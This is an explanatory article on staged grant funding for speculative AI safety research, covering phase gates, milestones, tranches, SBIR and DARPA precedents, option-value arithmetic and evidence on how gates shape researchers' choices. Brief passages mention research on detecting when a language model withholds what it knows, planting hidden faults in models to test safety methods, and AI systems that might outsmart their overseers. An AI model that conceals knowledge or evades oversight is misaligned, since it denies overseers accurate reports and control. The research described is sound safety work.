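# Staged Grant Funding for Speculative AI Safety Research: Phase Gates, Milestone Evidence and Licensing Income

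## What staged funding is and where it came from

In staged funding, a funder pays for research in parts and decides after each part whether to pay for the next. Funders use it mostly for work that may well fail, and some funders of AI safety research have adopted it. In a hypothetical case, two researchers suspect that a language model's internal activity changes in a recognisable way whenever the model withholds something it knows. Nobody has tested this, and they ask a funder for two years' pay. The funder offers three months' pay, £40,000 in total, and promises to decide about the rest on 30 June.

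Their project is speculative research, meaning that its central idea is untested and more likely to fail than succeed, but valuable if it works. The three months are a phase, a funded period of work with its own budget and aims. The aim of this phase is to find out whether the signal appears at all in two small models. The team agrees to hand over its code and a short written report at the end, whatever it finds. These are its deliverables. A milestone is a stated result or event, with a date, that the funder uses to judge progress. The team's milestone is to have tried its detector, by 31 May, on a model that wasn't used to build it. A team whose idea is wrong can still reach that milestone, but it would miss one that read "the detector catches nine lies in ten by 31 May".

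The decision on 30 June is the phase gate, where the funder chooses to continue, change, pause or stop the funding. It might pay for the remaining 21 months as planned, ask the team to try a larger model first, wait for a result from another group, or end the project. The funder can make the wrong decision by continuing a project that will fail (a false pass) or by ending one that would have succeeded (a false stop). If the signal is real but too faint to see in small models, stopping on 30 June would be a false stop, and the funder would probably never find out.

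Grant money after the gate can come as a tranche or a follow-on grant. A tranche is one part of an award that the funder pays separately from the rest, such as the first £40,000 of a signed £300,000 award. If the funder has signed for only £40,000, any later award that continues the work is a follow-on grant, whether it comes from the same funder or another. A team that passes the gate has some claim on the remaining tranches, but for a follow-on grant it usually has to make its case again, often against new applicants. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, offers tranches for longer or more expensive projects, "with later payments contingent on progress". A group can also try to continue its work by selling licences, which give permission to use intellectual property on stated terms, often for a fee, while the owner keeps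 the property.

### Screening, reporting and prizes

Many funders describe their process in "stages" without having a phase gate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a two-stage application for its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with awards of up to £200,000. Applicants first sent an eligibility statement and an expression of interest. The institute then invited a shortlist to write full applications with help from its staff, and it aimed to decide within four weeks of receiving them. Both stages took place before it paid anyone. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used a similar filter in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research, which began with a 300-word expression of interest. Screening of this kind selects among plans. At a phase gate, the funder has better evidence than a plan because it has already paid someone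 to try the plan for three months.

Progress reporting is easier to mistake for a gate, since it happens after funding begins and often uses the same milestones. *Project gates*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, distinguishes the two by timing and purpose. Project managers hold status meetings weekly or monthly to share information and solve problems. A gate review takes place at the end of a phase to decide whether the project should continue and under what conditions.

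ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, uses both routine progress monitoring and reviews that work as phase gates. Grantees file a quarterly update, which takes roughly two to four hours, and meet their programme team for about another hour. The team then rates the project green, amber or red. Amber means credible progress with known uncertainties, and ARIA expects many projects to be rated amber for much of their duration. A rating alone does not stop a project. Separately, the agency reviews projects at specified intervals against milestones negotiated with the researchers at the start. After such a review, the programme director may change the amount of funding or redefine the outputs. The agency may end the agreement if the researchers have neither made progress nor found another way to contribute to the programme.

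The Challenge Fund's payment rule falls somewhere in between. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have done the work and spent the money, and only once they have submitted a report based on milestones. A late report delays payment, but the payment is for the previous month's work, and no one has to decide each month whether the project should continue.

A prize pays only for the result. ARIA lists prizes among the mechanisms it may use instead of ordinary grants. Under a prize, the two researchers in the invented case would live on savings for three months and receive nothing if the signal did not exist. A funded phase would pay them whether or not the signal existed. This is the most important difference for speculative research, because a negative result is the most likely outcome. ARIA expects many of its "opportunity seeds", small awards of £10,000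 to £500,000 for up to three years, to show that an approach was not feasible. It counts that as an excellent result if the idea and the method were good.

### Four origins

Staged funding has several origins, none of them related to AI. In the 1960s, NASA was already dividing projects into phases, with a review after each. The version that most companies know comes from Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada. Cooper (1990) presented it in *Stage-gate systems* as a tool for managing new products. A typical system has five stages of prescribed work, each preceded by a gate where managers make a "go/kill" decision, as Cooper explains in *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*. According to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, an encyclopedia chapter, these decisions are made by the senior managers who own the resources that the next stage needs. This rules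 out committees that can only recommend funding.

Cooper added the idea that a gate needs written criteria and a real chance of ending the project. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) reports that only one product concept in seven becomes a winner, and that the best firms have gates "where mediocre projects really do get killed". The paper recommends a scorecard for early decisions, when financial forecasts are unreliable. Its six criteria are strategic fit, product advantage, market attractiveness, use of the firm's existing strengths, technical feasibility, and the balance of risk and reward. A funder of alignment research could use perhaps half of these, and market attractiveness would help it very little. Cooper also mentions a variant for technology development, in which the deliverable is new knowledge.

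The evidence for the method calls for some caution because it comes largely from benchmarking studies, which compare the habits of successful and unsuccessful firms, and successful firms may be better at many things at once. Stage-Gate is also a commercial product. Kumiega and Van Vliet (2008), in *A Software Development Methodology for Research and Prototyping in Financial Markets*, note that Cooper's consulting company holds the trademark. They borrowed the gates for trading software and allowed four outcomes: go, kill, hold, or return to an earlier stage. Research funders now use much the same outcomes.

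Public research funding got its best-known staged scheme from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, or SBIR. Roland Tibbetts, a programme officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), designed it in three phases to help small, high-technology firms that were losing out to universities and large contractors. The NSF began in 1977 with 42 Phase I awards and 21 Phase II awards, according to the official *Birth and History of the SBIR Program*, and Congress extended the scheme across the government in 1982. Eleven federal agencies now run it. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at NASA* (2026) sets out how the phases work there:

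| Phase | Purpose | NASA's terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Show that the idea is feasible | Up to $225,000 for 6 months |
| II | Develop projects that showed positive results | Up to $1.275 million for 24 months |
| III | Bring the result into use | No SBIR money; private investors or other federal budgets pay |

SBIR contributed the proportions (a small first award, then one five or six times larger) and the idea that the programme's own support should end. Its records also show how hard a real gate is to pass. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program at the National Science Foundation* (2008) found that the NSF funded 14 to 21 percent of Phase I proposals a year between 1994 and 2005, so most rejections came before any award. In most years from 1997 onward, it accepted 40 to 60 percent of Phase II proposals. Two estimates of the share of Phase I winners that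 applied for Phase II, one from a survey of firms and the other from the programme itself, were 68 and 80 percent. Multiplying the Phase II application and acceptance rates implies that between a quarter and a half of first awards led to a second.

In 1998 the NSF tried a different kind of gate, based on outside funding. A Phase II firm could receive a supplement, called Phase IIB, if it had raised two dollars elsewhere for every dollar it requested from the NSF. Every company that raised the outside money received the supplement, the National Research Council reports, so in practice outside investors made the decision. Congress extended this approach in the 2026 law that renewed SBIR, which created awards of up to $30 million that recipients must match in full with new money from other sources. Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) notes that agencies may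 pay these awards in stages as recipients meet milestones. Raising outside money is a sensible test of commercial promise, but a poor test of safety research whose results nobody can sell.

The delay in the same renewal exposed a weakness of paying in stages. The programme's legal authority ran out on 30 September 2025, and the president did not sign the new law until 13 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies could not issue new awards in between, so a firm that had finished Phase I that autumn could have met every milestone and still had no Phase II award to apply for.

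Another source of staged funding is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded high-risk technology for the US military since 1958. DARPA gives each programme to one manager, who serves for a few years. The manager funds several teams working toward the same technical goal and commonly splits the work into phases with measurable targets. At each gate, the manager decides what to fund next based on a plan for the whole programme, and may drop one approach because another is doing better or move money toward an unexpected result. ARIA's programme directors follow this model, and ARIA has cancelled an £18 million award in AI safety.

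Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, usually invest in rounds and reassess the company before each one, rather than providing all the money it will need at once. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to see what determines how often investors check on them. Investors checked more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending, where founders know far more than their backers and can more easily spend the money to suit themselves. Gompers describes investors as gathering information periodically and keeping the option to stop funding companies that have little chance of going public. Venture capital thus contributed the rule that gates should be closer together when outsiders can see less of what is happening. By that rule, two researchers with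 an idea and no assets should expect short phases. Venture investors, though, have a fairly clear picture of success, which is a company that can sell its shares to the public.

### AI safety research and the people who pay for it

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Early work is hard to judge, partly because the systems of most concern may not exist yet, so researchers study stand-ins. In one common design, described in Open Philanthropy's call, they plant a hidden fault in a current model and test whether standard safety methods can find or remove it. Success shows that a method works on a planted fault in a current model. Open Philanthropy warns in the same call that many current techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart the people overseeing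 it, so good results now may not carry over to far more capable systems.

Other projects produce theory, such as an account of why models generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Three months of work may yield a definition and half a proof, and few people can tell how close the proof is to completion. Negative results are also ambiguous. If the two researchers find no signal, there may be none, or their models may have been too small or their detector too crude. Cooper's managers could eventually check their decisions against sales figures, but a safety funder may have to wait for an AI system that no one has built yet.

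Four main kinds of funder make these judgements. The first is government institutes, of which the UK AI Security Institute is the leading British example. Its page *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applications have closed, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The second kind is foundations, and Coefficient Giving is a prominent one. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call, in grants that would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. The third kind is regrantors, which decide how to distribute money that others have donated. One example is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors.

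AI companies are the remaining kind of funder. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project. Because the research may find fault with these companies' own products, their money raises a question about independence, meaning a group's ability to choose its questions, publish its findings and criticise its funders without risking its survival. The categories of funder also overlap more than they seem to. The AI Security Institute lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ARIA as backers of the Alignment Project too, so a team that counts four possible funders may be counting the same money several times.

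For a team of two, a funder's rules on eligibility and payment can matter as much as its gates. Foresight Institute takes applications from individuals. The AI Security Institute aimed its Challenge Fund at researchers based in academic institutions and non-profit organisations, and would consider paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances. A pair with no host institution and no savings could be unable to afford the first month of work, even with a good idea and milestones they accepted.

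## Why paying in stages can be worth more than one large grant

Stages are hard on a team with no savings, and they take up the funder's time too, so a funder needs a good reason to prefer two payments to one. The usual reason is that the first payment buys information, which the funder can use before it spends the rest. Economists call the benefit an option value. A funder that may continue a project, but doesn't have to, can come out ahead on a project that would lose money if it paid for everything at the start. The argument rests on four premises:

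1. Most speculative projects fail.
2. A cheap first phase gives the funder some idea of which ones will fail.
3. The funder can really stop.
4. Stopping saves more than the gate costs.

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, illustrate the value of staging with a simple example. A project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody should fund it outright. Now suppose a test comes out positive one time in ten, and a positive result means the project has a 10 percent chance of success. The project is then worth $890 on average after its cost, so the test is worth running at any price below $89. The overall chance of success is still 1 percent, but the funder avoids spending $110 nine times out of ten.

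The test in this example never rejects a project that would have worked. Real gates do, and false stops change the sum considerably.

### A worked example

A hypothetical project has a £50,000 pilot, a £450,000 main phase and a 10 percent chance of success, which would be worth £4 million to the funder. If the funder pays for everything at once, it spends £500,000 and gets back £400,000 on average, for an average loss of £100,000.

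Now suppose the funder adds an imperfect gate after the pilot, passing 80 percent of the projects that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. Out of 100 such projects, 10 would succeed if funded to the end. The 100 pilots cost £5 million. The funder then passes 8 of the 10 good projects and 18 of the 90 bad ones. These 26 main phases cost £11.7 million, and the 8 successes are worth £32 million. After spending £16.7 million in total, the funder is £15.3 million ahead, or £153,000 for each project it started. Projects that pass the gate have about a 31 percent chance of success (8 in 26).

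The gain comes from stopping 72 bad projects, which saved the funder £32.4 million in main-phase money. The funder also stopped two good projects and so lost £7.1 million, the value of two successes minus the cost of their main phases.

In general, let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of success, *A* the cost of the pilot and *B* the cost of the main phase. Let *s* be the share of good projects that pass the gate and *f* the share of bad ones. Then

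average gain = *p* × *s* × *V* − *A* − (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) × *B*

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change to the example | One large grant | Staged grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | −£100,000 | £153,000 |
| The funder passes only 37% of good projects | −£100,000 | about £0 |
| The funder passes 58% of bad projects | −£100,000 | about £0 |
| The funder tosses a coin at the gate | −£100,000 | −£75,000 |
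| The chance of success is 40% | £1,100,000 | £1,032,000 |
| Success is worth £20 million | £1,500,000 | £1,433,000 |

If the funder recognises fewer than about 37 percent of good projects, the project is not worth funding even in stages. Staging may still lose less than one large grant would, but the funder would do better to decline the project. Similarly, using a coin toss to stop half of a set of losing bets reduces the loss, but declining all of them avoids it.

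The last two rows show that this gate does worse than a single large grant once the chance of success rises above about 34 percent, or the value of success above about £16.7 million, because it loses too much value by stopping projects that would have succeeded. This matters for AI safety, where some funders may value a success at far more than £4 million. Such a funder could still run the pilot, but it shouldn't stop automatically after a bad result. In the example, a project that fails the gate still has a 2.7 percent chance of success. If success is worth £4 million, that chance is worth £108,000, which is less than the £450,000 saved by stopping, so the funder should stop. If success is worth £20 million, the same chance is worth about £540,000, so the funder should carry on.

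All of this assumes that the funder can afford every project worth funding. With a fixed budget, staging looks much better. A budget of £50 million spent on single large grants pays for 100 projects and produces 10 successes. The same budget spent in stages pays for about 300 pilots and 78 main phases and produces 24 successes. These counts don't depend on how much a success is worth. But staging requires 300 ideas as good as the first 100, so the case for gates is stronger when a funder is short of money than when it is short of good projects.

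### How low the bar should be

The invented project has one gate and two possible outcomes. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) solves a more general problem, in which the funder can review a project continuously and quit at any point. Costs add up along the way, and the benefit arrives only if the project is completed.

At any moment the funder expects to spend a further *C* to finish. Its estimate of the final benefit follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how uncertain the benefit is. Roberts and Weitzman first assume that *σ* shrinks in proportion to *C*, so that halfway through the remaining spending the uncertainty has also halved. The funder should then continue if, and only if,

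*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ *μ*]

where *Y* follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. To find the right-hand side, take that curve, throw away everything below *μ*, and average what is left.

A funder that had to commit to the whole project at the start would need the expected benefit, *μ*, to be at least the total cost, *C*. If the funder can quit partway, the required *μ* is always lower than *C*, and it falls as the uncertainty, *σ*, grows. Once *σ* is more than about 1.25 times *C*, the required *μ* drops below zero. It can then make sense to start a project whose expected benefit is negative even before subtracting the cost of the research, because the funder would quit before a bad outcome arrived. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of drilling for oil. Drilling a particular well may lose money on average, but a seismic test is cheap and might show that this well is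 an exception.

In the worked example, the standard deviation of the benefit is £1.2 million and the remaining cost is £500,000, a ratio of 2.4. This ratio is only a rough check because an all-or-nothing payoff is far from a bell curve, but it supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic above.

Their analysis also implies that researchers who can choose the order of the work should begin with whatever resolves the most uncertainty per pound, as aircraft developers do when they test small models in a wind tunnel. If the early work is this informative, the funder should set a low bar at the start and a stricter one later. If every stage is equally informative, the funder should instead be stricter at the start, and a project with a long way to go needs an expected benefit close to its full remaining cost. When deciding whether to continue, the funder should ignore money already spent.

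Another of their results is harsher on long shots. When uncertainty is large relative to cost and the project is already close to the cut-off, the funder should continue only if the news is good. Average news is a reason to stop, because the bar for continuing rises as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. In the invented case of the two researchers looking for a lie-detection signal, "nothing surprising so far" might therefore be a poor reason to fund another 21 months.

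Roberts and Weitzman make two assumptions that are doubtful for this kind of research. They leave out sudden breakthroughs, where a little work changes the estimate a lot, and they assume that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove. A theorist with half a proof may be one idea away from finishing, and nobody can predict when that idea will come. A third assumption exaggerates what is lost by stopping. In their main model, a project that ends early leaves nothing behind, but a research pilot can leave code, data and a negative result that saves other people from repeating the work.

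### Can funders spot failures and act on them?

Speculative research, by definition, fails more often than it succeeds, but the claim that a funder can't avoid the failures by reading proposals more carefully needs evidence. Venture capital has better records on this than most kinds of research funding. Kerr and colleagues examined US start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2009. Investors lost money on about 55 percent of them. The 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns.

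They also obtained the internal scores of one successful venture firm, which had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The partners' average score at the time of the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual return. These scores cover only companies that the firm chose to back, so the partners may have been good at screening out hopeless applicants. But they could hardly tell the best from the worst among the companies they backed.

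How much a funder can learn from a cheap first phase depends on the field. Kerr and colleagues cite industry estimates that some internet companies that once cost $5 million to set up could later start for under $50,000, which made it practical to try many of them. In renewable energy, a company may have to build a large plant before anyone knows whether the technology works at a reasonable cost, and venture investors largely withdrew after learning this through costly experience. Terrapower, a nuclear start-up, got around the problem by simulating the inside of its reactor on supercomputers before building anything. Alignment researchers can do something similar by testing ideas on small models, provided the results carry over to larger ones.

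A funder that gets useful information must also be willing to act on it. According to Kerr and colleagues, large corporations often struggle to end failing projects because the managers in charge have careers at stake, the company can always find a little more money, and early results are often ambiguous. Venture firms partly solve this by bringing in a new investor at each round, who has no past decision to defend. Some of the best venture firms are among those that abandon projects most often. Kerr and colleagues also describe a model by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf in which organisations that can't stop projects choose less experimental ones to begin with. If that is right, a funder with a weak gate may waste money on bad projects and also avoid the long shots that the gate was meant to make affordable.

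Ending a project is also different from ending support for the group behind it. Schonander (2026) reports that 70 companies received a quarter of all SBIR awards from 2010 to 2024, winning 11,971 awards worth $5.3 billion. Schonander also cites Naval Postgraduate School research that found no consistent relationship between how much early SBIR money a company received and whether it later won Phase III awards, which indicate that an agency has adopted the technology. A company can keep winning first awards for new ideas without getting any of them adopted. This isn't necessarily bad, since a good research group will have many failures, but a funder that counts only the projects it stopped will overestimate how selective it is.

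### What the gate costs

The worked example assigns no cost to the gate itself, but real gates take time. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) reports that, among small US energy firms, applying for an SBIR grant could occupy one or two employees full time for two months. The first phase lasted about nine months, but second-phase money typically arrived nearly two years after the first award, so a firm could finish the first phase and wait about a year for the next payment.

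In the example, suppose that each team spends £10,000 worth of time on the gate, the delay makes a success worth 5 percent less, and a quarter of the teams that pass break up before the main phase can start. The average gain then falls from £153,000 to about £80,000. Most of the loss comes from the breakups, which would cost £51,000 on their own, compared with £16,000 for the delay and £10,000 for the time spent on the gate. These inputs are guesses, but breakups would be expensive under most plausible assumptions because they remove teams that have just passed the gate.

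A funder could instead pay every team while it decides. In the earlier example, three months' pay for the two researchers came to £40,000, a little less than the £51,000 lost to departures. Deciding in one month would cut the bill to about £13,000, so a faster decision may be the cheapest improvement a funder can make to a gate.

Teams also face what venture investors call financing risk, the danger that a sound project reaches its gate when money is scarce. SBIR firms faced an extreme version of this when the programme lapsed for six months. Kerr and colleagues point out that a company can protect itself by raising money less often, but its investors then have fewer chances to stop funding it. They expect this risk to be greatest for the most experimental technologies, even though staging is most valuable for them. The sum also leaves out any change in what researchers propose once they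 know a gate is coming.

### Evidence from US energy grants

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the published version of the same study, provides the best evidence on two-phase grants. It covers the SBIR programme at the US Department of Energy, where a firm could win about $150,000 for proof-of-concept work and then apply for up to $1 million. Winners of such grants may have been better firms all along, so Howell used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office decided the number of awards. The last winner and the first loser should therefore be much alike. Howell found no jump at the cut-off in firms' age, location, earlier patents or earlier investment.

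The first award made a large difference. In Howell's 2014 version, it raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 percent. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), which drew on 5,021 ranked applications from 1995 to 2013, found that winners later produced about 2.5 times as many patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. A different statistical model put that increase at only about 30 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

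The second award did much less per dollar than the first. It roughly doubled citation-weighted patents among firms that had not won before, but it had no measurable effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Its effect on venture capital was close to zero or slightly negative, though the estimates were imprecise. Howell calculated that even at the top of the plausible range for the second award's effect, the first did six times as much per dollar to attract venture capital. The evidence on second awards is weaker than the evidence on first awards because most competitions had too few second-phase applicants for a proper cut-off test, so Howell mainly compared winners with losers directly. If officials picked the better firms, this method would overstate the second award's benefits, which makes the finding of weak effects more convincing.

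Part of the explanation is that many of the most promising firms never applied for the second phase, so the department could not choose them. About 37 percent of first-phase winners did not apply. Of these, 19 percent had raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8 or 9 percent of the firms that did apply. Some had sold too much of the company to remain eligible, and others found that the paperwork wasn't worth the trouble once they had private money. Others had changed strategy, or their idea had failed.

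This evidence does not compare staged funding with a single large grant, since no firm in the study received the full $1.15 million at the start. It does support the claim that a cheap first phase can produce useful information. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a mark of quality. Howell concludes that the money mattered because it paid for prototypes, which investors could then examine. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy company, won a first award in May 2011 to model and test its design. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the test work.

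In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 first-phase awards and $112 million on 111 second-phase awards. If it had moved all the second-phase money to the first phase, it could have funded about 750 more firms. Howell presents this as a thought experiment and warns against reading it as advice, partly because the prospect of a second award may attract applicants to the first.

The warning matters even more for AI safety. The energy firms could raise private money after a good pilot, and much of the measured benefit was this private funding. A safety team with nothing to sell needs a second grant in place of the private money that Oscilla Power received, so Howell's weak second-phase results don't justify leaving out the main phase. Safety funders might still face a similar selection problem if the teams with the best pilots take jobs at AI companies before the gate.

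Howell's outcome measures are also a poor fit for safety research, because patents, revenue and venture capital mainly reflect a firm's own gains, whereas most of the benefit of safety research should go to other people. Cohen (2026) argues that the department's awards also stimulate innovation at other firms, a benefit that a comparison of winners and losers can easily miss.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI safety research is that first awards helped young firms and newcomers most. The effect on citation-weighted patents fell by about 20 percent for each award a firm had already received from the department. A new research group with no track record and no other income is in a similar position, even if it has nothing to sell.

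Results differ even within SBIR. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that biomedical firms that completed the second phase were more likely to receive venture capital afterwards, although this is a correlation and better firms may do both. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that firms that won open US Air Force competitions, where they could propose their own ideas, did better than the losers on military adoption, venture capital and patents, while winners of competitions on narrow, predefined topics did no better than the losers on any of the three. A safety funder that writes very specific calls should probably expect less from its first awards than Howell's energy results suggest.

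A safety funder could run a similar study if it ranked applicants before fixing the number of awards and tracked those it turned down. Gathering enough cases would take time, though. Howell's study drew on 428 competitions, while the first round of the Alignment Project produced just over 60 grants.

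## Whether gates push researchers towards safe projects

The calculations so far take the project as given, so the gate affects only how long the money lasts. But researchers choose what to propose, and they know a gate is coming. A team that will lose its income in three months unless it has results to show has a good reason to pick work that reliably produces them. If many teams reason this way, the funder will see good results at every gate but get little of the speculative research it wanted.

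### A known method and a new one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice. A researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method with an established chance of success, try a new method with an uncertain one, or do no real work. The new method at first seems less likely to succeed than the known method, but seems more likely to after one success. Exploring therefore means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works, and switching to the known method if it doesn't.

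*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) turns the model into a gold-prospecting game. One mountain yields gold half the time. In one version of the game, a second mountain has a 35 percent chance of being rich, in which case it always yields gold, and otherwise it never does. A player who stays at the first mountain for both periods finds gold once on average. A player who tries the second mountain first averages 0.35 finds in the first period and 0.675 in the second, because the player can stay after finding gold or go back to the first mountain after failing. The total is 1.025, so exploring is slightly better, although the first attempt fails about two times in three.

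In general, let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *q* the new method's chance at first, and *r* its chance after one success. Exploring produces more successes on average if

*q* ≥ *p* − *p*(*r* − *p*) / (1 + *r* − *p*)

The term after the minus sign is how much early success is worth giving up for information. In the game, this term is one-sixth, so the second mountain is worth trying if its chance of being rich is at least one in three.

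How the player is paid can change which mountain is the better choice. Each visit to the second mountain carries a slightly higher fee. If the player earns a tenth of the gold from both periods, the extra 0.025 finds from exploring don't cover the higher fees, so the first mountain is better. If the player earns a tenth of the gold from the second period only, exploring raises the average number of paid finds from 0.5 to 0.675, which easily covers the higher fees. A gate that required gold in the first period would discourage exploring. Players would pass it 50 percent of the time on the first mountain and 35 percent on the second, so a player who mostly wanted to keep playing would choose the first.

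Manso works out the cheapest contract that gets a researcher to try a new method when the funder can see results but not methods. It pays nothing for an early success, partly because the known method is more likely to succeed early, so the reward would favour it. Waiting also gives the funder better evidence of what the researcher did, since someone who succeeded early with the new method is more likely to succeed again. The contract does pay for a late success, even after an early failure, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

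Manso's contract sometimes pays for an early failure. Suppose the known method works 80 percent of the time, while the new one works 70 percent of the time at first and 95 percent after a success. An early failure is then 1.5 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, but two successes in a row are only 1.04 times as likely, so failure is better evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Routine research may often resemble this case, because an experienced team can usually finish it. Since a reward for failure also tempts people to do nothing, the contract combines it with a larger reward for two successes.

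In the model, stopping a researcher after an early failure discourages idleness but makes the known method more attractive. If idleness is the main temptation, the funder should stop more projects than it otherwise would. If the known method is the main temptation, the funder should make a binding promise to continue some projects that it will later want to stop. Manso shows that exploration always costs more to fund through a series of short contracts than through the best long contract, and that no series of short contracts works at all if the new method is burdensome enough for the researcher. By this reasoning, a signed award paid in tranches should encourage more exploration than a small grant with a possible follow-on grant, provided the tranches don't depend on early success.

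Unlike these contracts, grants usually pay salaries whatever the researchers find, so the main reward for success is the next grant. A grant funder can also learn something about the method by reading the proposal and inspecting the code. Manso notes that when the funder has such information, even if it is unreliable, the best contract uses it alongside the results.

### Pay and dismissal in the laboratory

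Ederer and Manso also tested the theory in experiments with 379 people, using a computerised lemonade stand. Players ran the stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The school was the best location, but a player who moved there had to change at least two other things to match the profits of the old strategy. Ederer and Manso assigned players to pay schemes at random.

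| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 47% | 45% |
| Same threat, with a pay-off for players who are stopped | 59% | 65% |

Players who were paid nothing for the first ten rounds explored the most and ended up with the highest profits. Those on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they put in less effort. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 for players who shared in the profits, and kept poorer records. Tolerating failure worked best when players' pay also depended on later results.

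The threat to end the game after round 10 most closely resembles a phase gate here, and it nearly halved the share of players who finished at the school. The last column excludes players whose game ended early, who were 18 percent of the group under threat and 27 percent of the group with a pay-off. When Ederer and Manso included everyone, using their location in round 10, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the benefit of the pay-off was no longer statistically significant. The pay-off increased exploration in the first ten rounds, though this effect was only just significant.

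Because players were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the threat caused the caution. But the result depended on the threshold Ederer and Manso chose. To continue, a player needed a profit of 800 francs (the game's currency) from the first ten rounds, which was possible without leaving the business district. A research gate has the same flaw if a routine project can reach its milestones more easily than a speculative one. If the milestones required something that only exploration could produce, the threat might encourage exploration, but Ederer and Manso did not test this.

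The stakes were also small. A session lasted about an hour, players earned $24 on average, and the pay-off was worth $2.50. Ederer and Manso had also designed the game so that there was something better to find. Thirty people played the gold-prospecting game. When the second mountain had a 35 percent chance of being rich, paying only for second-period gold raised the number who explored from 9 to 24. When the chance was 5 percent, ordinary performance pay earned the employer more, because over half of the players skipped the first period when they were paid only for second-period gold.

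### Evidence from working scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for a similar effect by comparing leading US biomedical scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, typically appointed investigators for five years, let them change projects freely and gave them detailed feedback. If it didn't renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder, typically lasted three years, paid for a defined project, and ended if it wasn't renewed.

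Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed grants from funders such as the NIH. They dropped people with no good match in the other group, weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes investigators, and compared how each group's work changed. By their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. Hughes investigators also worked on newer topics, and their later papers overlapped less with their earlier ones.

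The two groups' output stayed similar for three years after the appointments, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that had compared the groups at a three-year gate would have seen no advantage.

The Hughes programme also has gates, but the early one is lenient. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointments after the first term, and 28 percent of those who remained lost theirs after the second. The decision had no clear relation to an investigator's publication and citation counts at the first review, but depended strongly on both at the second. Investigators believed that the first reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had begun new and uncertain projects. The study therefore compares a lenient early gate with a strict one, and doesn't show what would happen without gates.

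It is also weaker than the laboratory evidence on causes, because nobody assigned scientists to the Hughes programme at random. Its judges may have picked people who were about to do bold work anyway. The institute also gave its investigators generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues point to a 35 percent rise in "flops", papers that attracted fewer citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, as a sign of riskier work. But total output rose by a similar proportion, so most of the extra flops could come from writing more papers. The change in topics is more convincing evidence of exploration. Even if the programme caused that change, the study can't separate the effects of the longer terms, the freedom, the feedback and the two years of wind-down money, since Hughes investigators received all of them together.

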